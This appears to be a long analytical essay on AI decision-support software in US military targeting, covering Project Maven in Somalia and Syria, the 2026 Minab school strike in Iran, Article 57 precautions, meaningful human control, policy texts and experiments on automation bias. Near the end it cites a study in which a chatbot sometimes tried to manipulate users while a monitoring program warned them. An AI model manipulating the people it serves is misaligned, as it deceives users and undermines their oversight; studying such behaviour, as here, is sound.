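In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Afterwards they needed only reasonable certainty, which Brian Castner of Amnesty International explained on Democracy Now! as "you're pretty sure". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors.

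The looser standard therefore covered about nine of the 24 months before Maven and, it seems, all of the 24 months after it. Strikes had already begun to increase before Maven. The blog CounterVortex dates the rise to the March rule change and counts 31 strikes in 2017 and 45 in 2018 up to mid-December. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, which would lead to more strikes. A lower standard of certainty would do the same, and would probably also increase the harm from each strike. Either cause, or both together, could produce the pattern in the table.

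If researchers knew which strikes had used the software, they could separate the two by comparing strikes with and without it in the same months, under the same rules. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a specific strike. If this is true, the military can't do the comparison either.

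Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is correct, but it is a weaker claim than the headline suggests. Harm per strike did not fall, which is slight evidence against the idea that the software made strikes much safer. But Maven could have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. In reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called its "superior technology" critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". These figures don't match that claim well, because Google was the original technology partner and Palantir stepped in after Google withdrew in 2018.

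The early software was also much cruder than the system US forces used in Iran. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, since developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven's overall accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other conflicts. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", which almost certainly does not refer to the risks to Somalis.

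One strike from the later period was rushed. On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike near the town of El Buur killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. Africa Command, the US headquarters responsible for Somalia, announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted the two deaths a year later (The Intercept, 2019). A military review quoted in *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) describes analysts "under perceived pressure to get the [strike] out as quickly as possible". The analysts could not agree on how many people were in the target vehicle or who those people were. The investigators still found that the staff had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

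No public record shows whether anyone used Maven in that strike. But the campaign averaged only about six strikes a month at the time, so the analysts were probably not rushing to clear a backlog.

The comparison would now be harder to repeat. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

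### A vehicle near Barisha

Manson's book also revealed that US forces used Maven in October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in northwestern Syria. Most of the surveillance was on his compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, about 300 metres away near the village of Barisha. The ground commander called in an attack.

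The vehicle was carrying three men. One of them, Barakat, later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, with pumpkin seeds and coffee. The attack killed his two friends, blew off his right arm and damaged his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review.

Even if Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. During the raid, with little time and most of the cameras pointing elsewhere, somebody then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. If the vehicle had been bringing fighters to rescue al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American lives. A detector that misses fewer vehicles gives a commander more of them to judge. Unless it also helps her judge them, some of the people inside may be worse off than if nobody had noticed them.

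### The pace of the Iran war

The Iran war put reviewers under far more pressure than Somalia had. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US Central Command reported a total of 5,500 by 11 March, and O'Connor puts it at 13,000 after a month. If all three figures cover only targets struck by US forces, the rate after the first day was a little over 400 a day and was about the same in both halves of the month.

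Israel's military said that Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. But by 11 March they had struck about 8,900 targets, so even 9,000 hours would average about an hour per target. In the final weeks before the attack, staff added hundreds more locations to the American list.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people about the war for a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The interviewees said Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon's chief AI officer explains in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that staff also used it to match targets with units. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven "supported" almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a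 target to picking an aircraft for a target that people had chosen years before.

Commanders insisted throughout that people approved every strike. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually gives the approval. On 11 March, Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decision. The New York Times reported the same day that US forces had probably hit a school by mistake.

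In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that his forces had mostly run out of targets in Iran, although the war was far from over. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He also thinks the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small", and that this will lead to mistakes. As with Israel's target bank, a staff that measures itself by targets struck will need a constant supply of new ones, whether or not striking them helps end the war.

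### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on what had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the site and the base as one compound. From 2015, a wall separated the school from the base, and by early 2016 they had separate entrances. By 2017, an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth.

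In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit office criticised the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

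Each entry in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. One of the Post's sources said that the Minab entry was probably the responsibility of either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, reports that the preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers used outdated DIA data to create the coordinates for the strike.

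The target platform also contained alerts for staff to recheck old intelligence. CNN's sources said senior commanders set these warnings aside for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three people, who believed the decision contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting, an optional check by the wider intelligence agencies. One former senior official considered it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a new campaign.

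Other safeguards had become weaker. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had slashed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the center, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that this ended its work on updating the no-strike lists. He also says that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. If the school was missing from it, software that checked the target against the list would have cleared it, however many times it repeated the check.

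Bloomberg's investigation in September 2026 added the most direct evidence about AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the specialist team's role.

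On the morning of 28 February, as news of the bombing spread, teachers called parents to come and collect their children. Some parents had already done so when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but a father who was waiting outside said he arrived at about 11:20.

Airwars has the most carefully documented death toll. According to the AP's reconstruction, Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 in March. Figures attributed to Iranian state media vary more. The AP gives a total of 168, the Post gives at least 175, and CNN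 gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Some outlets may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of children.

### The unpublished inquiry and the UN finding

The military worked out quickly that it had probably hit the school. It completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. An officer from outside Central Command then investigated and submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered a demand from Congress for the findings. Bloomberg reported in October that officials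 planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

The delay matters for later strikes as well as for accountability. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what it learned from interviewing those involved and let only a handful of officers read it, while other commanders were still striking Iran. The command had also not asked the DIA for the third stage of the damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence. One official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Both explanations may be honest, but staff were approving hundreds of targets a day at first, and months later most of them still could not learn from the investigation into the worst known mistake.

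A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It rejected the idea that the missiles had been aimed at the base and hit the school by accident. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) summarises this as a finding that US forces "intentionally targeted a school building".

That could still be consistent with a mistake over old data, because officers can aim at a building on purpose while wrongly believing that it belongs to a naval base. The press reports also quote two different crimes. Anzalone and Shalev quote the mission on "launching an indiscriminate attack", which concerns a failure to direct an attack properly at a military objective, while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which concerns aiming at something civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than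 a criminal court would require. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, so it had better evidence of where the missiles landed than of what the people who approved the strike believed.

### Bad data or misplaced trust

The evidence for bad data is the strongest because it includes satellite images in which anyone can see the wall and the play area, not just the accounts of anonymous officials. If the 2019 note had reached the target database, the school would very probably have survived, no matter how hurried the staff were or how much they trusted Maven.

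Old data does not fully explain the targeting of the school. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, while Oktenli estimated that the data was roughly nine years old. If the Times is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were already there. In that case, someone either failed to recognise a school in the images or approved the target without looking at them. Staff had also received alerts that the data was old. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

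It is harder to show that misplaced trust in the software made a difference. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and one former senior official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on one. If it was, officers working from a paper list might have approved it too. Lawfare likewise argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was at fault, and that it matters little whether AI was part of it. None of these accounts suggests that a vision model misidentified children as sailors.

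Maven could still have made a bad entry more dangerous. An old record that appears in a ranked list, with precise coordinates and a suggested weapon, may look recently checked. Feldstein warns that when a machine does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing work can speed up that kind of error.

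Bloomberg's sources were closer to the internal review than most of these commentators, so their report that some staff trusted Maven too much deserves weight. But they also listed old intelligence and staff cuts as causes. Erfan (2026) reports all three, though the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI.

The alerts make it harder to argue that people trusted the software too much. If CNN's sources are right, the people who approved the targets overrode a computer's warning that the data was old. They may have accepted the software's target recommendations but ignored warnings that would have meant more work, as people would if they mainly wanted to finish the list.

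David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, and nobody has reported otherwise. Even if he is right, this does not help much in choosing between the explanations, since a person could have approved the school as a target because of the old entry, a deadline, or Maven's recommendation.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision. Minab became known because so many children died there. If an error in the same database led to a missile strike on an empty warehouse that the navy had sold years earlier, it might never come to light. If one entry in 100 were out of date and reviewers caught none of them, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include 130 such mistakes. Nobody outside the military can say whether the true number is higher or lower, and the military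 can't either if it does not assess its strikes.

### Haste with a target already on the list

Haste seems an unlikely explanation for the strike on the school. The site was fixed, it had been in the database for more than ten years, and planners had chosen it before the war began. On paper, this was deliberate targeting, which is a slow process.

A target can be on file for ten years without anyone taking the time to check whether the site has changed. People familiar with the process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have received updated vetting. Haste can therefore lead to mistakes with listed targets too, and in one respect more easily than with new ones, because everyone can assume that someone else has already done the careful work.

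There seems to have been enough physical time to check the targets. Spending ten minutes on each of the first 1,000 would have taken about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for twenty analysts. This assumes that the analysts had recent images and knew what to look for, and a play area is easier to recognize as a warning sign in hindsight. Ten minutes would also not have been enough to identify every doubtful entry. Still, the United States chose the day the war began, so the shortage of time was largely procedural, in the terms of the earlier inquiries.

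One military argument for hitting as much as possible on the first day is that the enemy may be surprised only then. Naval officers who are in their barracks at ten in the morning may be gone by noon. But this is a weak reason to include a particular building when a warning about its data is unresolved. The staff would have lost little by leaving it for a second wave, even if it had really been a naval office.

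How reckless it was to set the warnings aside depends partly on how many of the first 1,000 targets the platform flagged, a figure nobody has published. If it flagged 50, staff could have checked them all in an afternoon, and skipping them would be hard to defend. If it flagged 900, the alerts would have been of little help in finding the worst cases, and commanders would have had to delay most of the attack to act on them. In that second case, the decision to proceed with data they knew to be old covered the whole campaign, and someone made it well before any officer looked at the entry for Minab.

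## What law and doctrine ask of the person who decides

Under the law of war, the people who plan and approve an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians, but no treaty specifies how long an officer must spend on a target. For the school in Minab, an assessment of what was feasible could cover what staff might have checked in the weeks before the war, as well as what they could see on the first morning.

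### Article 57 and the word "feasible"

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm to civilians. They must warn civilians unless circumstances rule it out, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. A general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians applies throughout military operations. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but governments widely accept its core duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

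Article 57 also requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If an analyst's doubt proves right an hour after approval, the attack has to stop, even if the aircraft is on its way. But the staff will learn this only if they keep checking. The Israeli officers who went seven hours without checking on the money changer learned nothing that would have made them cancel. The duty to cancel therefore depends on the duty to verify, which extends only to what is feasible.

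When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Other governments use nearly the same words. On one reading, urgency is one of those circumstances and reduces the precautions that are feasible. An officer who sees a rocket launcher about to fire does not have to wait for a second drone, and hardly anyone disputes that example. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war goes somewhat further and accepts that a precaution may not be feasible if it would endanger the mission or the commander's own troops.

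### Haste that the attacker chose

Suppose a headquarters is short of time only because its commander scheduled 1,000 strikes for one day. If urgency always lowers what is feasible, she can say that her staff could manage only a few minutes per file. On a stricter reading, she can't rely on that argument, because she could have chosen a different schedule.

The wording of Article 57 gives the stricter reading some support. Its duties fall on people who plan attacks as well as on those who approve them, so the duties begin while there is still time to check. The lawyers who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to evaluate potential targets. A commander cannot set up such a system in the last ten minutes before a strike.

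One of the closest precedents comes from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. On 5 June 1998, Eritrean jets attacking the airport at Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs around a school and killed dozens of civilians. The two countries' claims commission did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It thought someone might have entered the wrong data into the aircraft's computers in the confusion of the day. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, partly because the pilots and programmers were inexperienced and Eritrea had not properly investigated afterwards. The ruling was not about speed and bound only the two countries, but the commissioners considered how the air force had prepared for the attack and what it did afterwards, as well as the attack itself.

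The stricter reading goes too far if taken literally, because attackers choose the timing of most attacks. Surprise can save soldiers' lives, and the definition of "feasible" expressly includes military considerations. A more workable test would be whether there was a military reason to strike this target so soon, and whether that reason was worth the risk of skipping a check.

Suppose the 1,000 targets include 50 ships that will put to sea once the war starts and 950 buildings. Twenty reviewers who spend half an hour on each file can check the ships in 75 minutes and the whole list in 25 hours. Surprise may justify some haste with the ships, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry with the buildings, since the commander could have begun the review a day earlier or struck the buildings a day later. She might have good reasons to hurry with particular buildings, either because they hold missiles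 that the enemy will move or because later waves will face alert air defences, but those reasons would not apply to all 950.

It is harder to say how far back the inquiry should go. If a ministry cuts its civilian-harm specialists a year before a war, its officers have fewer people to ask on the first day. The Eritrean case suggests that a state can't always use weaknesses it created as an excuse. However, Article 57 regulates attacks, and reading it as a rule about peacetime budgets would be a stretch.

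### What a reasonable commander would have done

The usual test of proportionality is how a hypothetical reasonable person would judge the attack. Lawyers who reviewed the bombing of Yugoslavia for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed the "reasonable military commander", because they doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced officer would put the same value on a military advantage. In 2003, judges at the same tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, and asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties.

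This standard protects a rushed officer from being judged in hindsight. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. They considered the situation as it appeared to him, and he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, although they were not.

A commander also has to make reasonable use of the information she has, including any on-screen alert that a target's data is old. The standard does not require her to redo her analysts' work. Relying on software can be as reasonable as relying on analysts if she knows how often it is wrong about this kind of target and sees no sign of trouble, and she may then need only a minute to decide.

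The standard's weakness is that it compares officers with other officers. If every headquarters comes to approve targets in thirty seconds, a commander who does the same may look reasonable. A legal minimum, such as ten minutes, would not change with common practice. But ten minutes would be far too long for an incoming missile and possibly too short for the warehouse, and an officer could wait that long without reading the file.

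### Whether software turns judgement into arithmetic

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two legal scholars in the Netherlands, argue that lawyers have worried too much about autonomous weapons and too little about software that advises people. They dispute the assumption that such software is harmless because a person still decides. From reports on Israel's systems, they conclude that it now performs core targeting tasks: identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They argue that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

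Bo and Dorsey's article concentrates on precautions. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) makes a related argument about proportionality, which she fears decision-support systems will reduce to "mere numerical computations", pushing aside legal reasoning and ethical deliberation. She thinks the problem predates AI. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US commander needed a superior's approval. The cutoff was meant to determine who reviewed a strike, but officers who have it in mind may treat any number of deaths below it as acceptable. Software could strengthen this effect by producing a precise-looking estimate for every file within seconds.

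Two strikes can have the same expected number of civilian deaths but carry different risks. For example, one strike will almost certainly kill four civilians, while another has a nine in ten chance of killing nobody and a one in ten chance of killing forty, because a school next door may be in session. The expected number of deaths is four in both cases, so a limit of five permits both. A commander who saw only that number would have no reason to treat them differently. If she knew about the school, she would ask someone to find out whether it was open.

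A counterargument is that the same software can improve precautions. Dorsey accepts that it can sometimes help prevent violations of the law, though she concentrates on the risks. She cites an article by Meerveld and colleagues titled *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*. The law partly supports this counterargument, because a commander can hardly say that checking a target against the no-strike list was not feasible if a program can do it in a second. Article 57 may therefore require more of commanders who have better tools. In the school example, the software could display both outcomes and suggest a call to find out which is more likely.

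Both arguments describe what software could do, but the evidence that it has already turned proportionality into arithmetic is mixed. Officers in Gaza described applying a fixed limit to every junior militant, but the high command set that limit. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and put more weight on the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The testimony about at least some units is too strong to dismiss, but it supports Dorsey's point that the habit of deciding by numbers is older than the software. An army could also use the estimates without a fixed limit.

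### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have tried to describe more directly what the person must contribute. In 2013, Article 36, a British group named after the protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It asked for three things. The operator and planners need adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

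The group was writing about autonomous weapons, but its first demand also fits decision support well. B., who listened for a man's voice and approved the file, took a positive action, though it is less clear that he had adequate information.

Article 36 did not specify a time. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, demanded "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target", but did not say how much time would be sufficient.

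The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will, on which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Meaningful control then has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
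- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises his or her own moral responsibility for its effects.

Here the "system" includes the people and procedures around the machine, so the test can apply to a headquarters that uses Maven. At Minab, tracking failed because the analyst's note about the site never led to a change in the target list, although everyone involved would presumably have treated a school as a reason not to strike.

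Neither condition sets a minimum time. An air-defence battery could satisfy both in a few seconds if its designers had set it up well and someone competent had decided when to switch it on. Eight hours of watching the wrong car in Kabul did not satisfy tracking. The theory seems right about control, because it treats time as a means of noticing reasons. It is less useful for checking whether a particular officer did her job. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer or the general who set a threshold, so a headquarters might meet it while the people who approve strikes hardly think. Applying the theory also requires agreement on which moral reasons are relevant, and a staff under orders to find 5,000 targets may not share its critics' view.

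### What the current texts cover

Military policies mostly avoid the word "meaningful". US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as the American policy on human oversight. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that no fixed level suits every situation. A commander can exercise judgment early, for example when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

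The directive covers decision support only marginally. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds and ranks possible targets for an operator to choose from. Software that builds a target list for a whole headquarters is not obviously part of any weapon, and it does not need the extra approval by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which covers planning and targeting software, calls for shorter cycles rather than more time for review. It also directs officials to include "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. That leaves the law as the main limit on what the military may do with a model, and how much review time the law requires depends largely on what "feasible" means.

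The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an American initiative, is broader than the directive. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under one provision, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias. This clearly covers an officer who approves targets from Maven. However, the declaration is voluntary, and an officer who understands a system's limits may still lack the time to act on that knowledge.

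British and NATO policies also cover military AI in general. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean supervising a weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. The policy's principles, and a 2024 directive on applying them, extend to other defence AI and require the relevant people to understand a system's outputs. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" but, like the British documents, don't specify how long judgement takes.

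China's public position is narrower. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves beyond what people expect. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, and so would all decision support. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026), from a US Defense Department institute, describes decision support as central to the Chinese idea of "intelligentized warfare". It says China's strategists want to make sense of a situation and act before an adversary can organise a response, which is close to Boyd's argument. If this American reading of Chinese doctrine is right, China's proposed ban leaves out the AI that matters most to its own plans.

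| Text | Status | Covers decision support? | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 (1977) | Treaty | Yes, as part of any attack | Whatever is feasible |
| US Directive 3000.09 (revised 2023) | Internal order | Mostly not | No minimum |
| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | Internal order | Yes | Pushes for shorter cycles |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Yes | No minimum |
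| British policy (2022 and 2024) | Internal policy | Yes | No minimum |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Yes | No minimum |
| Chinese proposal (2022) | Proposal | No | No minimum |
| UN experts' draft (December 2025) | Draft | No | No minimum |

### The UN talks and the gap they leave

The last row comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), written by the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines these systems as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on a weapon's targets, area of operation, duration and number of attacks. It also calls for states to reduce automation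 bias.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks, records that the chair asked delegates which factors should decide the necessary "amount and timing" of human judgement. The December draft limits how long a weapon may operate but does not address how long a person should think. The talks had also moved away from the campaigners' vocabulary. The title of a side event at the experts' last session, listed on the UNODA programme, included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

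The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, also records Russia insisting that states should choose their own forms of human control and saying that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the words on control and human judgement create no new legal standard. Given those reservations, the agreed wording may commit governments to little beyond what Article 57 already requires.

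On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably.

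The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes further. It asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the use of other objects can change. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it by the afternoon, but a weapon with the morning's instructions would still attack it. The school in Minab had changed in the same way, but a person approved that strike, so the proposed restriction would not have applied. The ICRC does not propose extending the restriction to decision support, which would rule out the warehouse as a target, along with much ordinary targeting.

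The draft's limits, including the limit on the number of attacks, apply to software that finds and selects a target and then fires by itself. They do not apply if the same software waits for an officer to press a button, even if she presses it every ten seconds. A government that found the rules on autonomous weapons burdensome could therefore escape them by adding a person who has no time to judge each attack.

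Dorsey points out that the UN weapons talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013. Decision support has no comparable forum. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general in December 2024, but it mainly led governments and others to submit their views. Spoljaric (2026) demanded in *ICRC president*, her statement to the Security Council three days after the Geneva decision, that no "weapon, technology or method of war" put the fighting beyond human control. That wording is broad enough to include targeting software.

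Governments have reasons to keep the weapons talks narrow. "Decision support" can mean anything from Lavender to a spreadsheet of fuel stocks, and governments have already needed more than a decade to get this far on autonomous weapons. A bigger subject would probably take longer. Article 57 also applies to every strike already, whatever software the staff used. But a commander can comply with it only if she knows which checks were possible and which of them her staff skipped. The newer texts do little to ensure that she knows this, apart from general duties to train people and make systems understandable.

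## Changes to the screen and the advice

Software designers could change what the screen shows, and when, to help a commander see what her staff have and haven't checked. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on online volunteers doing low-stakes tasks. One useful exception is the US Navy's research after the *Vincennes*, which tested experienced officers.

### Making people think first

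A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think about a decision before they can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists this way, or have to rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. In one forcing design, participants answered before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

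| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy that bad advice had cost. The three designs did about equally well.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though people caught more of the AI's errors. The figures imply that forcing also made people slightly worse at using good advice, with accuracy falling from about 72 to 67 percent on questions the AI got right. That drop is too small to be sure of. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. A headquarters might reasonably accept some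 loss of overall accuracy, since approving a strike on a bakery is usually worse than passing over a real rocket store. If the first mistake is treated as five times as bad as the second, forcing is worthwhile once the AI is wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

Newer results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. When a separate program monitoring the conversation warned people at the right moment, they followed the manipulative recommendations 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent without warnings. When people also had to type a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, which was not reliably different from either. There is no sign that typing a reply helped, though with about 30 people in each group,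 the result does not show that it did harm either.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 373 people received AI advice while judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This task resembles targeting more than the carbohydrate task does, because participants had to judge whether someone was dangerous.

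### Giving doubtful cases more time

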